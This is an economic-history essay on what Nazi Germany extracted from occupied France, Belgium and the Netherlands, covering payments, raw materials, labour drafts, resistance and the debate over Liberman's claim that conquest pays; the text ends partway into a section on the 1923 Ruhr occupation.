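The official figures valued imports at forced exchange rates and missed what the army brought in duty-free. A new estimate can correct both faults, but it still omits goods that were never imported, such as a lorry that a German unit bought and used in France.

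According to Pfister's summary, German imports doubled between 1939 and 1943. Germany sent no goods in return for 40 per cent of its imports from 1940 to 1944, which it financed through clearing debts and occupation costs. France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Italy supplied 60 per cent of the total. Arms production used 80 per cent of the imported part-finished goods, and 70 per cent of the imported finished goods were armaments. These proportions suggest that the occupied countries contributed much more than workers to the German arsenal. Scherner and White go further, arguing that Germany could not have fought a long war on several fronts without foreign war material, consumer goods and labour.

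### Coal, ore and food

*Die Bedeutung der besetzten Gebiete für die Rohstoffproduktion 1943* (Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, 2015) reprints raw material figures compiled by Rolf Wagenführ, the chief statistician in Speer's ministry. The figures compare monthly output in "Greater Germany" with output in all the occupied territories, east and west.

| Average monthly output in 1943, thousand tonnes | Greater Germany | Occupied territories | Occupied as % of German |
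|---|---|---|---|
| Hard coal | 23,200 | 6,400 | 28 |
| Iron ore | 910 | 437 | 48 |
| Crude steel | 2,550 | 337 | 13 |
| Aluminium | 20.8 | 9.7 | 47 |
| Copper | 15.6 | 2.1 | 13 |
| Pyrites | 97 | 86 | 89 |
| Nitrogen | 76.7 | 30.5 | 40 |
| Sulphuric acid | 173 | 42 | 24 |

The occupied territories were a major source of aluminium, which aircraft factories needed, and of pyrites, from which chemical works made sulphuric acid, but they produced little steel. In 1938 the total output of the occupied West had been about 86 per cent of Germany's, but in 1943 all the occupied territories together made only 13 per cent as much steel as "Greater Germany". One reason is probably that "Greater Germany" included annexed districts such as Lorraine, with its ore and steelworks. Another is that coal was short.

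These figures measure what the mines and works produced, much of which never went to Germany. Belgian coal might heat a Belgian house, or fire a Belgian furnace making parts for a German order. In the second case Germany benefited from the coal through the parts, but their value already includes the coal, so adding the two would count it twice. The French prosecutors argued that much of the raw material officially left to France also went to firms working for the Germans.

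Food is harder to trace, partly because farmers hid so much of it. Klemann estimates that hidden production in the Netherlands rose from 8 per cent of farm output in 1941 to 20 per cent in 1942 and 1943 and about 40 per cent in the last two years of the war. He used assessments of crop condition that experts around the country made before each harvest, which the ministry of agriculture converted into numerical ratings. Klemann compared the pre-war ratings with the harvests that followed to work out what yield a given rating implied, then applied the result to the wartime ratings. The difference between that yield and what farmers declared was his estimate of hidden production.

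Buyst and Lefebvre admire the calculation but think its results are somewhat too rosy. For 1945 only grassland had a rating, so Klemann inferred the other crops from it and arrived at a hidden share of 54 per cent, which he himself doubted. He had no ratings for fish and used the livestock figure instead. The estimates for the middle of the war are much better founded. They indicate that about a fifth of Dutch farm output was escaping official collection by 1942, although German buyers could still get some of it at black-market prices.

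Germany also took imported foods that the Netherlands could not replace, including a third of its cocoa beans and a large part of its coffee. Supplies of home-grown food held up better, and until September 1944 the Dutch food office could guarantee rations that nearly met people's needs.

French rations were much worse, falling as low as 900 calories a day for an adult, according to the prosecutors' figures. Deliveries to Germany and farmers keeping produce off the official market both contributed to this, so the rations cannot be used to measure how much food left the country.

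Real consumption per head in Germany fell by about a quarter between 1938 and 1942, then held fairly steady until 1944. Rationing gave civilians a better-balanced diet than they had in the First World War. Foreign food helped make that possible, but consumption figures alone do not show what share of Germany's food came from abroad, or from the three western countries in particular.

### The Dutch boom

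The Germans captured most of Dutch industry undamaged. According to an article in volume 105 of the historical journal *Bijdragen en Mededelingen betreffende de Geschiedenis der Nederlanden*, no one, not even the general staff, had thought to sabotage the factories.

German offices disagreed about how to use Dutch raw materials. In June 1940 an official from the Reich leather office arrived to seize the country's stocks at the same time as an army officer arrived to have Dutch factories make boots. Göring wanted as much raw material as possible moved to Germany, while Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the Reichskommissar, wanted Dutch firms to process it in the Netherlands. Under their compromise, firms kept enough materials for six months and had to sell the rest.

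German orders came to 902 million guilders in 1940, or 15 per cent of Dutch GDP in 1939, although the occupation began only in May. Klemann measured their effect through jobs, using the records of the state accident insurer, which counted work in units of 300 eight-hour days. He raised the figures for food and shoes to allow for hidden production.

| Full-time jobs in Dutch industry, thousands | Metal | Textiles | Building | All industry |
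|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 153 | 73 | 175 | 860 |
| 1939 | 162 | 83 | 190 | 906 |
| 1940 | 154 | 77 | 198 | 908 |
| 1941 | 182 | 68 | 236 | 1,005 |
| 1942 | 182 | 61 | 187 | 951 |
| 1943 | 177 | 49 | 168 | 863 |
| 1946 | 200 | 65 | 221 | 1,003 |

In the summer of 1940, between 400,000 and 500,000 Dutch people were out of work. The state had stopped placing orders with Dutch industry, and Hitler had sent the Dutch army home. By December Seyss-Inquart was boasting in a Nazi newspaper that unemployment had been solved, and Klemann thinks he was close to the truth. Builders were busy with airfields, and shipyards with naval orders. Some demand came from the Dutch themselves. Families who had lost their homes in the bombing of Rotterdam needed furniture, and woodworking jobs rose by 35 per cent in 1941.

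Klemann shows that the removal of unemployed workers to Germany was a minor cause of the disappearance of unemployment before 1942. About 125,000 men went to work in Germany for longer periods in 1940 and 1941, most of them more or less willingly, and over half were commuters who lived near the border. In the same years employment at home was 245,000 jobs above its 1938 level, and industry accounted for about 60 per cent of the increase.

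The boom was real, but the job figures overstate it. Because 1938 was a poor year, nearly a third of the growth in industrial jobs up to 1941 had taken place by 1939, before the Germans came. Jobs also grew faster than output, because the authorities had forbidden dismissals and mills kept workers they had little work for. A wool weaver who had minded two or three looms before the war had only one in 1941. The accident insurer's records account for shorter hours but not for workers having less to do during them.

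Dutch firms made good profits in the first years of the occupation, although German orders earned them only a little. From 1942, German exploitation and strict price controls squeezed their margins. By then they had invested heavily, because demand was strong and they had to adapt their plants to new materials and customers. Klemann finds that this investment added more capacity than was lost to poor maintenance and to German confiscation and destruction, so Dutch industry could produce more in 1945 than in 1940.

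This contradicts an older view, which the economic historian Richard Griffiths still held in 1990, that the occupation left the Netherlands with much less capital than before. Herman de Jong sides with Klemann and calls the story of an industry in ruins partly a myth. Employment in 1946 was already back at its 1941 level, which supports them but is not conclusive. Firms had kept a core of their staff through the last winter of the war and could restart quickly, and some hidden production became legal again.

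Even the plunder of the final winter, which people remembered vividly, was small compared with what came before. A German officer reported early in 1945 that the Germans had removed 396,000 tonnes of goods since September, no more than about 3 per cent of Dutch imports in 1939. Much of this was material that German customers had supplied for their own orders. Germany had bought up the valuable Dutch stocks years earlier.

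### Deliveries and payments compared

The French prosecutors valued the manufactured goods that France delivered at 184.6 billion francs, or 203.1 billion including the northern districts that the Germans ran from Brussels. Over the same period France paid Germany about 862 billion francs. Manufactured goods therefore account for less than a quarter of the money, and the share may be even lower, because the prosecutors did not know how many of the goods Germany had paid for. The rest was spent on such things as food, raw materials, transport, services, soldiers' shopping and inflated black-market prices. France may have given up two-fifths of its output in 1943, but far less than that reached the German forces as equipment.

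By the end, Germany had used 99 per cent of the occupation costs that France had paid, so unspent money does not explain the gap. The figure comes from Hans Hemmen's final report, which the prosecutors read into the record (Nuremberg Trials Project, *Transcript for IMT*, 1946).

In the Netherlands, payments can also fall while the work done increases. German orders were worth 920 million guilders in 1941, 794 million in 1942 and 868 million in 1943. As materials ran short, German customers increasingly supplied their own, and from 1942 the figures cover only the work. In an invented example, a Dutch shipyard charges 100 guilders for a boat in 1940, half for steel and half for labour. In 1942 the customer provides the steel, and the yard charges 60 guilders for a boat that takes more work. The recorded value of the order has fallen by 40 per cent, although Germany is using more Dutch labour.

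These orders totalled about RM 5.1 billion up to March 1944, at the official rate. The whole Dutch contribution was RM 12 billion by the Berlin tally, so orders to industry made up roughly two-fifths of it.

Buyst and Lefebvre criticise Klemann partly for how he classified such deliveries. He treated goods that the occupier bought with Dutch public money as transfers for which the country got nothing. They reply that in national accounts a sale is an export as long as the supplier is paid, wherever the money comes from, and that only outright robbery is a transfer. They argue that Klemann's approach therefore makes the income left to the Dutch look far too low.

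Dutch firms did sell these goods, but Germany bought them with occupation costs, which were themselves a transfer from the Dutch state. If a yard sold a boat for 100 guilders that Germany had levied from the Dutch Treasury, the country exported a boat and gave away 100 guilders, leaving its people with 100 guilders less to live on. The objection that the goods were sold is stronger for deliveries that Germany paid for in marks, because on paper the Nederlandsche Bank owned a claim of equal value. The Dutch lost that income only when the claim turned out to be worthless.

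## What extraction cost and what limited it

To collect this money, Germany had to keep officials, police and soldiers in each country. The cost of the occupation has to be subtracted from the RM 56.4 billion that France, Belgium and the Netherlands had contributed by March 1944.

### Officials and police

The occupied countries did most of the collecting. In France, Vichy's tax offices, price inspectors and police raised the money and enforced the rationing, and Vichy paid their salaries from its ordinary budget. The German military commander supervised them with an administrative staff made up mostly of civilian officials in uniform, according to INHA, the French national institute of art history.

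Supervision could cost Germany little, as the railways show. French railwaymen kept running the trains in the occupied zone under German control. When an engineer in a key goods-traffic post seemed to be obstructing military transport by passive resistance, the Germans asked for his removal rather than taking over his office. The request went to the French minister responsible, and the engineer lost the post.

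Occhino and colleagues attribute this cooperation to a rough consensus in the French political class that collaboration was the lesser evil, because it replaced violent seizure with peaceful seizure. Collaboration also kept the cost of extraction low for Germany. According to the Wilson Quarterly, Vichy voluntarily handed over far more money and manpower than the armistice required because it expected Britain to surrender soon and hoped for a good place in Hitler's Europe. "Voluntarily" is too strong for a government with hundreds of thousands of its soldiers still in German camps, but Germany seldom had to use force to get the money.

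Counting the whole cost of the German police in France as a cost of extraction overstates what extraction cost, because Germany would have sent some of them even if it had wanted no French goods. The first detachment of the security police and SS intelligence service arrived in Paris in June 1940 to gather information and track the Reich's enemies. Chemins de mémoire's *German police and agents in Occupied France* describes its senior officers as young, middle-class ideologues, 60 per cent of them graduates and a third with doctorates.

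By a rough calculation, administration and policing would have taken about 7 per cent of the revenue Germany received from the three countries. This assumes that Germany kept 100,000 officials and police there, and that each cost RM 10,000 a year in pay, food, housing and lost work at home. Both figures were chosen to be high. The total would have been RM 1 billion a year, against revenue of about RM 14.5 billion. At the same cost per person, Germany would have needed nearly 1.5 million officials and police to use up all the revenue.

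### Garrisons and coastal defences

The army cost much more, but how much of that counts as a cost of extraction depends on what the soldiers were there to do. Guarding a coal mine against saboteurs was part of the cost of extraction. Liberman's narrow sense of "paying" excludes the cost of fighting the war, so it leaves out the divisions that waited on the Channel coast for the British and Americans, as well as the Atlantic Wall.

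One can reasonably argue for counting both anyway. Germany had to defend the French coast only because it had conquered France, and a ruler deciding whether to invade a country will want to know what holding it would cost. But without the conquest, Germany would still have needed an army in the west to face France and Britain. Even in the full sense, then, only the difference in cost between the two armies is a cost of the conquest.

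France provides some evidence on how many soldiers extraction required. Until November 1942, the zone governed from Vichy had no German garrison and kept an army of 100,000 men. Economic policy was much the same in both zones, and taxpayers and savers in the unoccupied zone helped to fund the levy. France was already paying 37 per cent of its official GDP in 1941. German troops moved into the south because Allied successes in North Africa had exposed Vichy's military weakness, not because the French had stopped paying. This suggests that the garrison's size depended more on the danger of an Allied landing than on the needs of collection. It does not prove that Germany could have done without soldiers, because its troops in the north and the French prisoners it held were a threat to the whole country.

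The best figure for the cost of a garrison comes from Belgium. Belgian experts estimated it at no more than 400 million Belgian francs a month, or 20.4 billion for the 51 months from June 1940 to August 1944. That is 31 per cent of Belgium's occupation costs and 16 per cent of everything it paid, including clearing. The experts had a motive to choose a low figure because they were arguing for a smaller charge, and the number of troops changed during the war. But the heads of the German military government agreed that the charge was excessive.

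The next table applies the Belgian proportion of 31 per cent to the occupation costs of all three countries. It also gives a worst case, in which all occupation costs went on controlling the countries. That case counts the Atlantic Wall and the French money that Germany spent on the Eastern Front as costs of extraction.

| RM billion, France, Belgium and the Netherlands, to March 1944 | Belgian proportion | Worst case |
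|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| Upkeep of troops, and defences | −12.7 | −41.0 |
| 100,000 officials and police | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| Left for Germany | 39.8 | 11.5 |

In the worst case, Germany still kept most of what it obtained through clearing, which mainly paid for deliveries to Germany and for labour there. On the more realistic assumption, it kept 70 per cent of the revenue.

Both columns leave out the work that occupying soldiers could have done elsewhere. Even if the French paid for a soldier's upkeep, he was unavailable to a German factory or another front. If each man would have produced RM 3,000 worth of goods a year at home (again an assumption), keeping about a million men in the three countries throughout the period would cancel out the 11.5 billion left in the worst case. Canceling out the 39.8 billion would take 3.4 million men. But this cost, too, counts as a cost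 of extraction only for soldiers who were there to hold the population down.

### Strikes, slow work and sabotage

Resistance could have reduced the gain by forcing Germany to keep more police and troops and by cutting output. The best-known strikes were large but short. Workers in and around Amsterdam struck for two days in February 1941, and those around Liège for about a week in May. Miners in northern France stayed out for about two weeks in May and June. A strike across much of the Netherlands in the spring of 1943 lasted several days. If every worker in an industry stopped for two weeks and nobody made up the lost work, the industry would lose about 4 per cent of its annual output, and the whole economy would lose a fraction of that.

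Deliberately slow work is much harder to measure, because in the records it looks the same as the effects of shortages. Dutch wool weavers produced less per hour in 1941 because they were short of yarn. A hungry miner also digs less coal, whether or not he means to resist. No one can now separate these causes for a whole economy, so any figure for output lost to deliberate slowness would be a guess.

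Sabotage is better documented, and it often targeted German transport rather than factory output. On the night of 15 April 1942, four members of a communist resistance group derailed a train at Airan, near Caen. Chemins de mémoire reports that 28 German servicemen going on leave died. The attack was severe by the standards of that year, but Germany lost no French goods in it.

Hiding goods probably hurt the occupier more than sabotage did. By March 1944, French black-market prices had cost Germany about RM 4.6 billion, or 13 per cent of the French contribution, although some of this loss is notional. Most of the farmers and shopkeepers were presumably after the money, but their motives made no difference to the effect on Germany.

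Liberman and Klemann disagree about much else, but they agree that resistance didn't decide how much Germany got. According to Occhino and colleagues, Liberman held that output declined because raw materials were short, not because of active or passive resistance. Klemann, in his chapter for Broadberry and Harrison, writes that sabotage did not cause the relative failure in France. The timing supports them, since the western economies ran short of coal and materials from the autumn of 1941, well before sabotage was common.

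### The demarcation line

Resistance might have been rare because the Germans let Frenchmen govern. If so, Vichy helped keep German costs low. The armistice of June 1940 made it possible to test this by dividing France into a zone under direct German control and a zone under Vichy.

Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, used a regression discontinuity design to compare municipalities just either side of the demarcation line. Northern and southern France differed in many ways before the war, but neighbouring villages close to the line should have been much alike, provided the Germans had drawn it more or less arbitrarily at the local level. Any sudden change in resistance at the line would then be an effect of who governed.

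They found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side and attributed this to co-optation. They argued that groups given a share of power had less reason to fight, and that violent resistance was stronger in areas dominated by groups that Vichy excluded.

Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, replied that the two sides of the line differed. The zone under direct rule had far more double-track railway, which the Resistance attacked because the German army needed it to move troops. Monteiro and Kocher, in *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*, note that the Germans had drawn the line partly to keep these railways in their own zone.

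The study area consists of 1,548 communes, the smallest French municipalities, in the departments of Charente, Cher, Saône-et-Loire and Vienne. Within 20 kilometres of the line, the average commune in the occupied zone was 3.6 kilometres from a double-track railway, and the average commune on the Vichy side 11.7 kilometres. Kocher and Monteiro then compared communes with such a railway only with one another, and likewise those without. They repeated the exercise with Ferwerda and Miller's own counts of sabotage, which produce the figures below. (The number of railway communes in each zone, and the averages in the last row, follow from the published means and test statistics.)

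| Communes within 20 km of the line | Occupied zone | Vichy zone |
|---|---|---|
| Number of communes | 372 | 338 |
| With a double-track railway | 106 (28%) | 33 (10%) |
| Acts of sabotage per commune with such a railway | 2.57 | 2.76 |
| Acts of sabotage per commune without one | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Acts of sabotage per commune, all communes | 0.80 | 0.41 |

The last row shows twice as much sabotage under direct German rule as under Vichy because 28 per cent of communes in the occupied zone had the railway, compared with 10 per cent in the Vichy zone. The two rows above it show slightly more sabotage under Vichy, both among communes with a railway and among those without. If the railway had reached 28 per cent of Vichy communes too, and the sabotage rate in each group had stayed the same, the Vichy zone would have had 0.90 acts per commune, more than the occupied zone.

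Kocher and Monteiro also ran regressions closer to the original method, controlling for railways. They made 50 estimates, for sabotage and for armed attacks, with bands of 5 to 25 kilometres. The zone had no statistically significant effect at the 90 per cent level in 45 of them. Chance alone would produce about five significant results in 50, although these estimates overlap and are not independent.

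Another problem is that Ferwerda and Miller left out the communes that the line cut through, because they could not tell on which side an attack had taken place. This removes 106 of the 119 communes whose centres lay within 2.5 kilometres of the line, so the comparison has almost no data at the border, where it is supposed to be strongest.

The small numbers also weaken the reply. In Kocher and Monteiro's data for the period before the Normandy landings of 6 June 1944, railway communes within 5 kilometres of the demarcation line had 1.5 acts of sabotage each in the occupied zone and 0.18 in the Vichy zone. This gap could easily be chance rather than an effect of direct rule, because it comes from some 24 acts in 16 communes against two in 11. In the 20-kilometre band the gap shrinks to 0.94 against 0.79, and across all communes it reverses.

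Railways therefore explain the difference that Ferwerda and Miller found, at least for sabotage. Rule through Vichy may have reduced resistance somewhat, but evidence from this border cannot show it. Co-optation may still help explain who resisted. Using a larger database drawn from some 160,000 file cards that French historians compiled after the war, Monteiro and Kocher report a preliminary finding that both resistance and repression varied with the local strength of the far left and far right.

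The total number of attacks matters more to the cost of extraction than their distribution. The averages imply about 230 recorded acts of sabotage in the four departments before the landings, or little more than one a week over nearly four years. These were only about a third of the sabotage in the study. Most of the rest came in the summer of 1944, when the Resistance was working with the Allied armies and Germany had little time left to collect anything.

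### Coal and raw materials

Before the war, the western economies depended on goods from overseas. France bought British coal, all three countries imported their oil and most of their textile fibres, and Dutch farmers fed pigs and poultry on foreign grain. The British blockade stopped nearly all of these imports. Germany had acquired factories and workers that could produce only as long as stocks lasted or someone else supplied them. Germany was the only large supplier left, and it was short of the same goods.

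The way the Germans divided France made matters worse. They annexed the Moselle department in Lorraine and attached the Nord and Pas-de-Calais, which had the country's largest coalfield, to the military administration in Brussels. The Vichy government had to keep the rest of French industry going with coal it had little control over.

A simplified, invented example shows how a coal shortage reduces deliveries. A French region receives 1,000 tonnes of coal a month. Trains, power stations and waterworks burn 300 tonnes however much the factories produce. The other 700 tonnes go to steelworks that supply a lorry factory, and each lorry takes one tonne. The factory therefore makes 700 lorries a month. The German army has ordered 500 of them, and French customers buy the other 200.

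Coal supplies now fall by a fifth, to 800 tonnes. The trains and power stations still need 300, which leaves 500 for steel, so the factory makes 500 lorries. All of them go to fill the German army's order, leaving none for French customers. When supplies fall again, to 700 tonnes, the steelworks have 400, the factory makes 400 lorries, and the army is 100 short.

The coal supply falls by 30 per cent over the two stages, and lorry production falls by 43 per cent because trains and power stations get coal first. In the first stage, only French customers lose deliveries, so Germany's share of output rises from 71 to 100 per cent. Deliveries to Germany fall in the second stage, because there are no French deliveries left to cut. A high German share of an industry's output can therefore be a sign that deliveries to Germany will soon fall.

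Real economies are more flexible than this one. In another chapter of the volume by Broadberry and Harrison, Mark Harrison describes how Mancur Olson, an American air force officer who became an economist, asked why blockade and bombing had not made enemy economies collapse. Olson concluded that certain uses of goods are essential but no particular good is, and that people can usually find another way to serve those uses. Dutch experience supports his conclusion to a surprising degree. Raw material imports collapsed, but Klemann finds that legal economic activity fell by only about a quarter, and that total activity, with a modest correction for hidden production, fell by 14 per cent at its lowest point in 1944.

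France had less success. Klemann writes that its legal economic activity fell by about half, although its hidden economy was relatively large. He blames the Nazi leaders, who refused to replace the coal and raw materials France had lost. He thinks their principle that Germans always came first backfired.

Whether Berlin should have sent more coal depends on how the French would have used it. If 100 tonnes sent to the lorry factory had produced the 100 missing lorries, using French workers and machines that otherwise stood idle, Germany would have received everything the coal made. The same coal would have needed scarce German workers if it had stayed in Germany. But if the French had used half of it to heat houses, each tonne that reached a factory would have had to produce twice as much as a tonne used in Germany to be worth sending. Klemann is probably right about firms that worked on German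 orders, but his argument is weaker for the French economy in general, because Germany could not have supplied the whole economy with coal without closing factories of its own.

In 1940, according to Occhino and colleagues, the Nazi leaders planned to turn France into a mainly agricultural country with a few industries. The Foreign Office wanted to use French industry for the war and slowly won support, but it prevailed only when the advance into the Soviet Union stalled in the winter of 1941–42. By then the stocks that French factories had held in 1940 were running down, and Germany had lost more than a year in which it could have used them better.

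### Taking the workers

When Germany could not supply enough coal to workers in occupied countries, it could move them to where coal was available. It had moved prisoners of war this way from the beginning, and from 1942 it moved civilians too. Klemann links that decision directly to the shortages. In his account, disappointing deliveries strengthened the more fanatical Nazis, who had Hitler's support for what Klemann calls a hunt for labour.

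The method became steadily more violent. At first young men received orders to report to a railway station. When many stayed away, the authorities rounded up people of the right age in cinemas, at football matches and on the streets.

Between September 1941 and the autumn of 1943, the number of French civilians working in Germany rose by about 600,000, but the number of French prisoners fell by more than 200,000. Some prisoners went home under Laval's exchange scheme, and others stayed as civilian workers. Germany therefore had a net gain of only about 400,000 French workers after a year and a half of bargaining, decrees and round-ups.

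Klemann adds that in western Europe, for each person taken, two went into hiding. This changes the sum for the occupier, who loses the work of three people at home and gains the work of one. Let V be what a worker produces in a year at home, s the share of that output which Germany takes, h the number who hide for each one drafted, and G what the drafted worker produces in Germany. Drafting him pays Germany only if

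G > (1 + h) × s × V

French and Dutch industry delivered between a third and a half of its output to Germany. If nobody hid to avoid being sent to Germany, Germany gained from taking a worker once he produced more than a third to a half of what he had produced at home. If two others hid for each worker taken, Germany also lost its share of their output, so he had to produce between 1 and 1.5 times as much as he had at home. Even a well-equipped German factory might not have got that from an unwilling man in an unfamiliar job, and Germany also had to feed and house him.

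The formula also helps explain why Speer and Sauckel could both think they were right. A worker drafted from a French factory that delivered 70 per cent of its output to Germany would have had to become more than twice as productive for Germany to gain, so Speer had good reason to protect such factories. But a man whose factory had no coal was producing almost nothing for Germany, so Germany lost very little by drafting him. Sauckel's case therefore looked stronger as the coal shortage worsened. Each round of the draft then took more workers from firms that did have coal, so deliveries fell further and the demand for workers grew again.

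Klemann concludes that the draft damaged the local economies far more than it helped Germany. The draft very likely did hurt France, Belgium and the Netherlands, but whether Germany lost by it is less certain, because the calculation treats everyone in hiding as idle. Many of them worked on farms or in small workshops, and some of what they produced reached German buyers through the black market. The two-to-one ratio is also rough. Applied to the 600,000 or so additional French civilians, it would put 1.2 million people in hiding, nearly as many as the 1.4 million French people then working in Germany. That seems high, even allowing for the volunteers and former prisoners among the 600,000, who gave nobody a reason to hide.

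The estimate that all foreign labour in Germany was worth RM 41 billion, about 10 per cent of war expenditure, needs a similar correction, because it doesn't subtract what the workers, and those who hid from the labour draft, would have produced at home. The deduction could be considerable for workers from the West, whose home industries were delivering a large part of their output to Germany. Klemann's totals imply a lower figure even before this deduction, since unpaid booty and forced labour together make up only 6 per cent of the cost of the war. The two estimates cover different things, however. The larger one includes workers from countries allied with Germany and probably also wages that already appear in the clearing accounts.

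French prisoners of war were a much better source of workers for Germany than drafted civilians. They had been in German hands since 1940, so putting them to work drove nobody into hiding, and the threat of keeping them also gave Germany leverage over Vichy. In the autumn of 1943, after Sauckel's recruitment campaigns, they still made up more than half of the French workforce in Germany.

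## Whether the result is general: Liberman's argument and other occupations

After a realistic deduction for the cost of troops, officials and police, Germany kept about 70 per cent of what it took from France, Belgium and the Netherlands. Most writers on conquest would have expected far less. Either they were wrong about modern economies, or western Europe under the Nazis was unusual.

The liberal case against conquest, which Richard Cobden and Norman Angell helped to develop, began with trade. *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks 1999) summarises the argument that a state that conquers a trading partner destroys a market for its own exports and ends up poorer.

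Later scholars put more weight on nationalism. Klaus Knorr in the 1970s and Robert Gilpin in the early 1980s held that conquering an advanced country no longer paid because its people would not work for a foreign ruler. The ruler would need large forces to put down uprisings, and strikes, sabotage and slow work would reduce the surplus he could take. Liberman calls this the "quagmire" view. Brooks writes that scholars accepted it so widely that very few gave the gains from conquest more than a page or two.

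### Liberman's argument

Liberman (1993) replied in *The Spoils of Conquest* that a ruthless invader can exploit an industrial society by repressing opposition and compelling people to collaborate. He tested the argument on five occupations in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996).

Liberman's argument starts from the surplus that people produce beyond what they need to live. A subsistence farmer eats most of what he grows, so a conqueror who takes a third of it may kill him. A Dutch metalworker produced far more than he needed to stay alive and fit for work. Suppose that people need $1,000 a year to live. A country with an income of $2,000 per head then has $1,000 per head to spare. A country with twice that income has $3,000 per head to spare, so a conqueror can take three times as much per head without starving anyone.

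Liberman also thinks modern societies are easier to control. Better transport and communications help an occupier find and punish people who resist. Most workers no longer grow their own food, so the occupier can make them work by threatening to let them starve. People who own houses and firms, or hold good jobs, also have more to lose by resisting.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera had argued the opposite in 1990. He wrote that an advanced economy needs a free press, foreign travel, personal computers and photocopiers, which a police state has to forbid because they also spread subversive ideas. Liberman answered that technology also helps the police. He thought bar codes, miniature microphones, video cameras and computerised data banks had more uses in surveillance than in revolt. Brooks, who disagrees with Liberman about much else, finds this answer persuasive.

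Ruthlessness is what turns these advantages into revenue. In simplified form, a person resists only if

B > p × L

where B is what resistance is worth to him, counting pride and the hope of liberation, p is the chance that the occupier catches him, and L is what he loses if that happens. Modern policing raises p, and a comfortable life raises L. But if the worst punishment is a small fine, L stays low and better policing changes little. Modernity and ruthlessness therefore multiply each other's effect. Liberman expects an occupier who cannot use harsh methods, whether because of his own morals, foreign opinion or economic dependence, to meet mass opposition and get little.

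### Western and eastern Europe

Nazi Germany ruled rich and poor countries at the same time, so one can compare them under a single conqueror. The figures in the first, second and fourth columns below come from Hein Klemann's chapter for Broadberry and Harrison. The third column divides contributions by income. Its ratios are useful only for comparing regions, because they mix marks with dollars and several years' payments with one year's income.

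| | Income per head in 1938 ($ of 1990) | Contribution per head to the end of 1944 (RM) | RM per $100 of yearly income | Non-Jewish civilian deaths, % of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 4,593 | 1,170 | 25 | 0.6 |
| Czech lands | 2,772 | 560 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Balkans | 1,563 | 420 | 27 | 3.1 |
| Eastern Europe | 2,161 | 90 | 4 | 6.7 |

The income figures for the Czech lands and the Balkans cover wider regions, and the Czech death figure covers all of Czechoslovakia. Klemann's table lists a Czech contribution of RM 1,019 per head, but RM 4.2 billion divided by 7.5 million people is RM 560.

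People in the West contributed 13 times as much per head as people in the East, though their incomes were only 2.1 times as high. Even if everyone needed $1,000 a year to live, the western surplus per head was only about three times the eastern one. So development explains a gap of two or three to one, and something else must explain the rest.

Part of the remaining gap arises because these contributions leave out unpaid booty and forced labour, which made up much of what Germany took in the East. In Klemann's totals, the two come to RM 24.6 billion for all of occupied Europe. If all of it had come from the East, the eastern contribution would rise to RM 326 per head and the gap would shrink to 3.6 to one, not far above what the difference in surplus predicts. That assumption is extreme, since France alone supplied a great deal of booty and hundreds of thousands of prisoners. The true gap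 lies somewhere between 3.6 and 13 to one, and its place in that range depends partly on how Klemann's sources valued forced labour.

Racial policy and fighting also reduced what Germany got from the East. The Nazis ranked Slavs below western Europeans and denied rations to people who did no useful work for Germany. Workers from the East who went to Germany lived in barracks, wore marked clothing, and got less pay and food for longer hours. As the front moved back and forth, armies lived off the land behind it and destroyed what they could not carry when they retreated. Because the East was poor, Slavic and also a battlefield, figures from the East alone are not enough to separate the effects of these conditions.

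The Czech lands are a useful case because they were Slavic and industrial and saw hardly any fighting until the last weeks of the war. Germany wanted their coal, steel and machinery, and set official rations higher there than elsewhere in occupied Europe to keep production going. Relative to income, the Czechs contributed about four-fifths as much as western Europeans, and fewer non-Jewish civilians died in Czechoslovakia than in the West. Klemann concludes that racism mattered less than what a country could produce and how near it was to combat. That seems right for the treatment of Slavs, but it does not hold for Jews, whom Germany murdered regardless of the value of their work. Of Czechoslovakia's 365,000 war dead, 277,000 were Jewish civilians.

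The Balkans fit Liberman's argument less well. They were the poorest of the four regions, yet relative to income they contributed as much as the West. German forces requisitioned food for Rommel's army in North Africa from people there who had little to spare. If the figures are right, a conqueror can take a large share of a poor country's income for a few years if he disregards the deaths this causes. The figures are uncertain, however, because runaway inflation in Greece makes the payments hard to convert into marks and the income figure covers several countries that Germany did not occupy. The comparison supports Liberman on the amount a developed country yields, but offers little support on the share of its income that a conqueror can take.

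The East also complicates the word "ruthless", because Germany was far more brutal there than in France and got far less. According to the Wilson Center's *Occupied Economies*, a summary of Klemann and Kudryashov's book, Germany kept production going in western Europe and the Czech lands, while in the East and the Balkans plunder led to partisan warfare and the collapse of normal society. The inequality above may explain why, since L is the *extra* loss a person suffers by resisting. If he expects the occupier to starve or deport him anyway, he loses little more by joining the partisans. Threats work on people who believe they will be left alone if they obey, and in 1941 most non-Jewish people in Amsterdam or Lyon had reason to believe this, while many people in Minsk did not.

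Scherner and White also write that Germany mobilised the more developed countries more thoroughly, but they cite Liberman's book for this, so it is not a separate finding. Their example of Denmark is more useful. Denmark was rich, but Germany ruled it mildly in the first years and got a much smaller share of its output than of French or Dutch output. Liberman would expect this of a restrained occupier, although Germany may simply have chosen to ask Denmark for less.

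### Belgium, the Ruhr, Japan and the Soviet bloc

Germany had also occupied most of Belgium from 1914 to 1918. By Brooks's account, Liberman concedes that this occupation brought no significant reward and blames a lack of ruthlessness. An American-led relief commission fed the Belgians throughout, so a man who refused German work could still eat. When Germany deported about 120,000 workers in 1916 and 1917, protests from neutral countries helped end the deportations. Germany faced no such restraint in the Second World War, and Belgium paid it 128 billion francs.

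But the two occupations differed in Germany's apparent chances of winning as well as in its ruthlessness. During the First World War the Belgian army held a corner of the country to the end, with its king in command and the British and French beside it. In 1940 the army surrendered after eighteen days, France fell within weeks, and for a time most Belgians had good reason to think Germany had won. Whether people collaborate may depend more on how long they expect the occupier to stay than on how brutal it is. Liberman's argument requires fear of punishment to matter more than that expectation, and comparing the two Belgian occupations cannot show whether it does.

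France led the occupation of the Ruhr, which began in January 1923 after Germany, already behind on its reparations, missed its coal quota for the thirty-fourth time in thirty-six months. French, Belgian and Italian engineers entered the basin to collect the coal, with troops to protect them. The German government called for passive resistance and paid for it by printing money, which completed the collapse of the mark. In September a new government under Gustav Stresemann called off the resistance.

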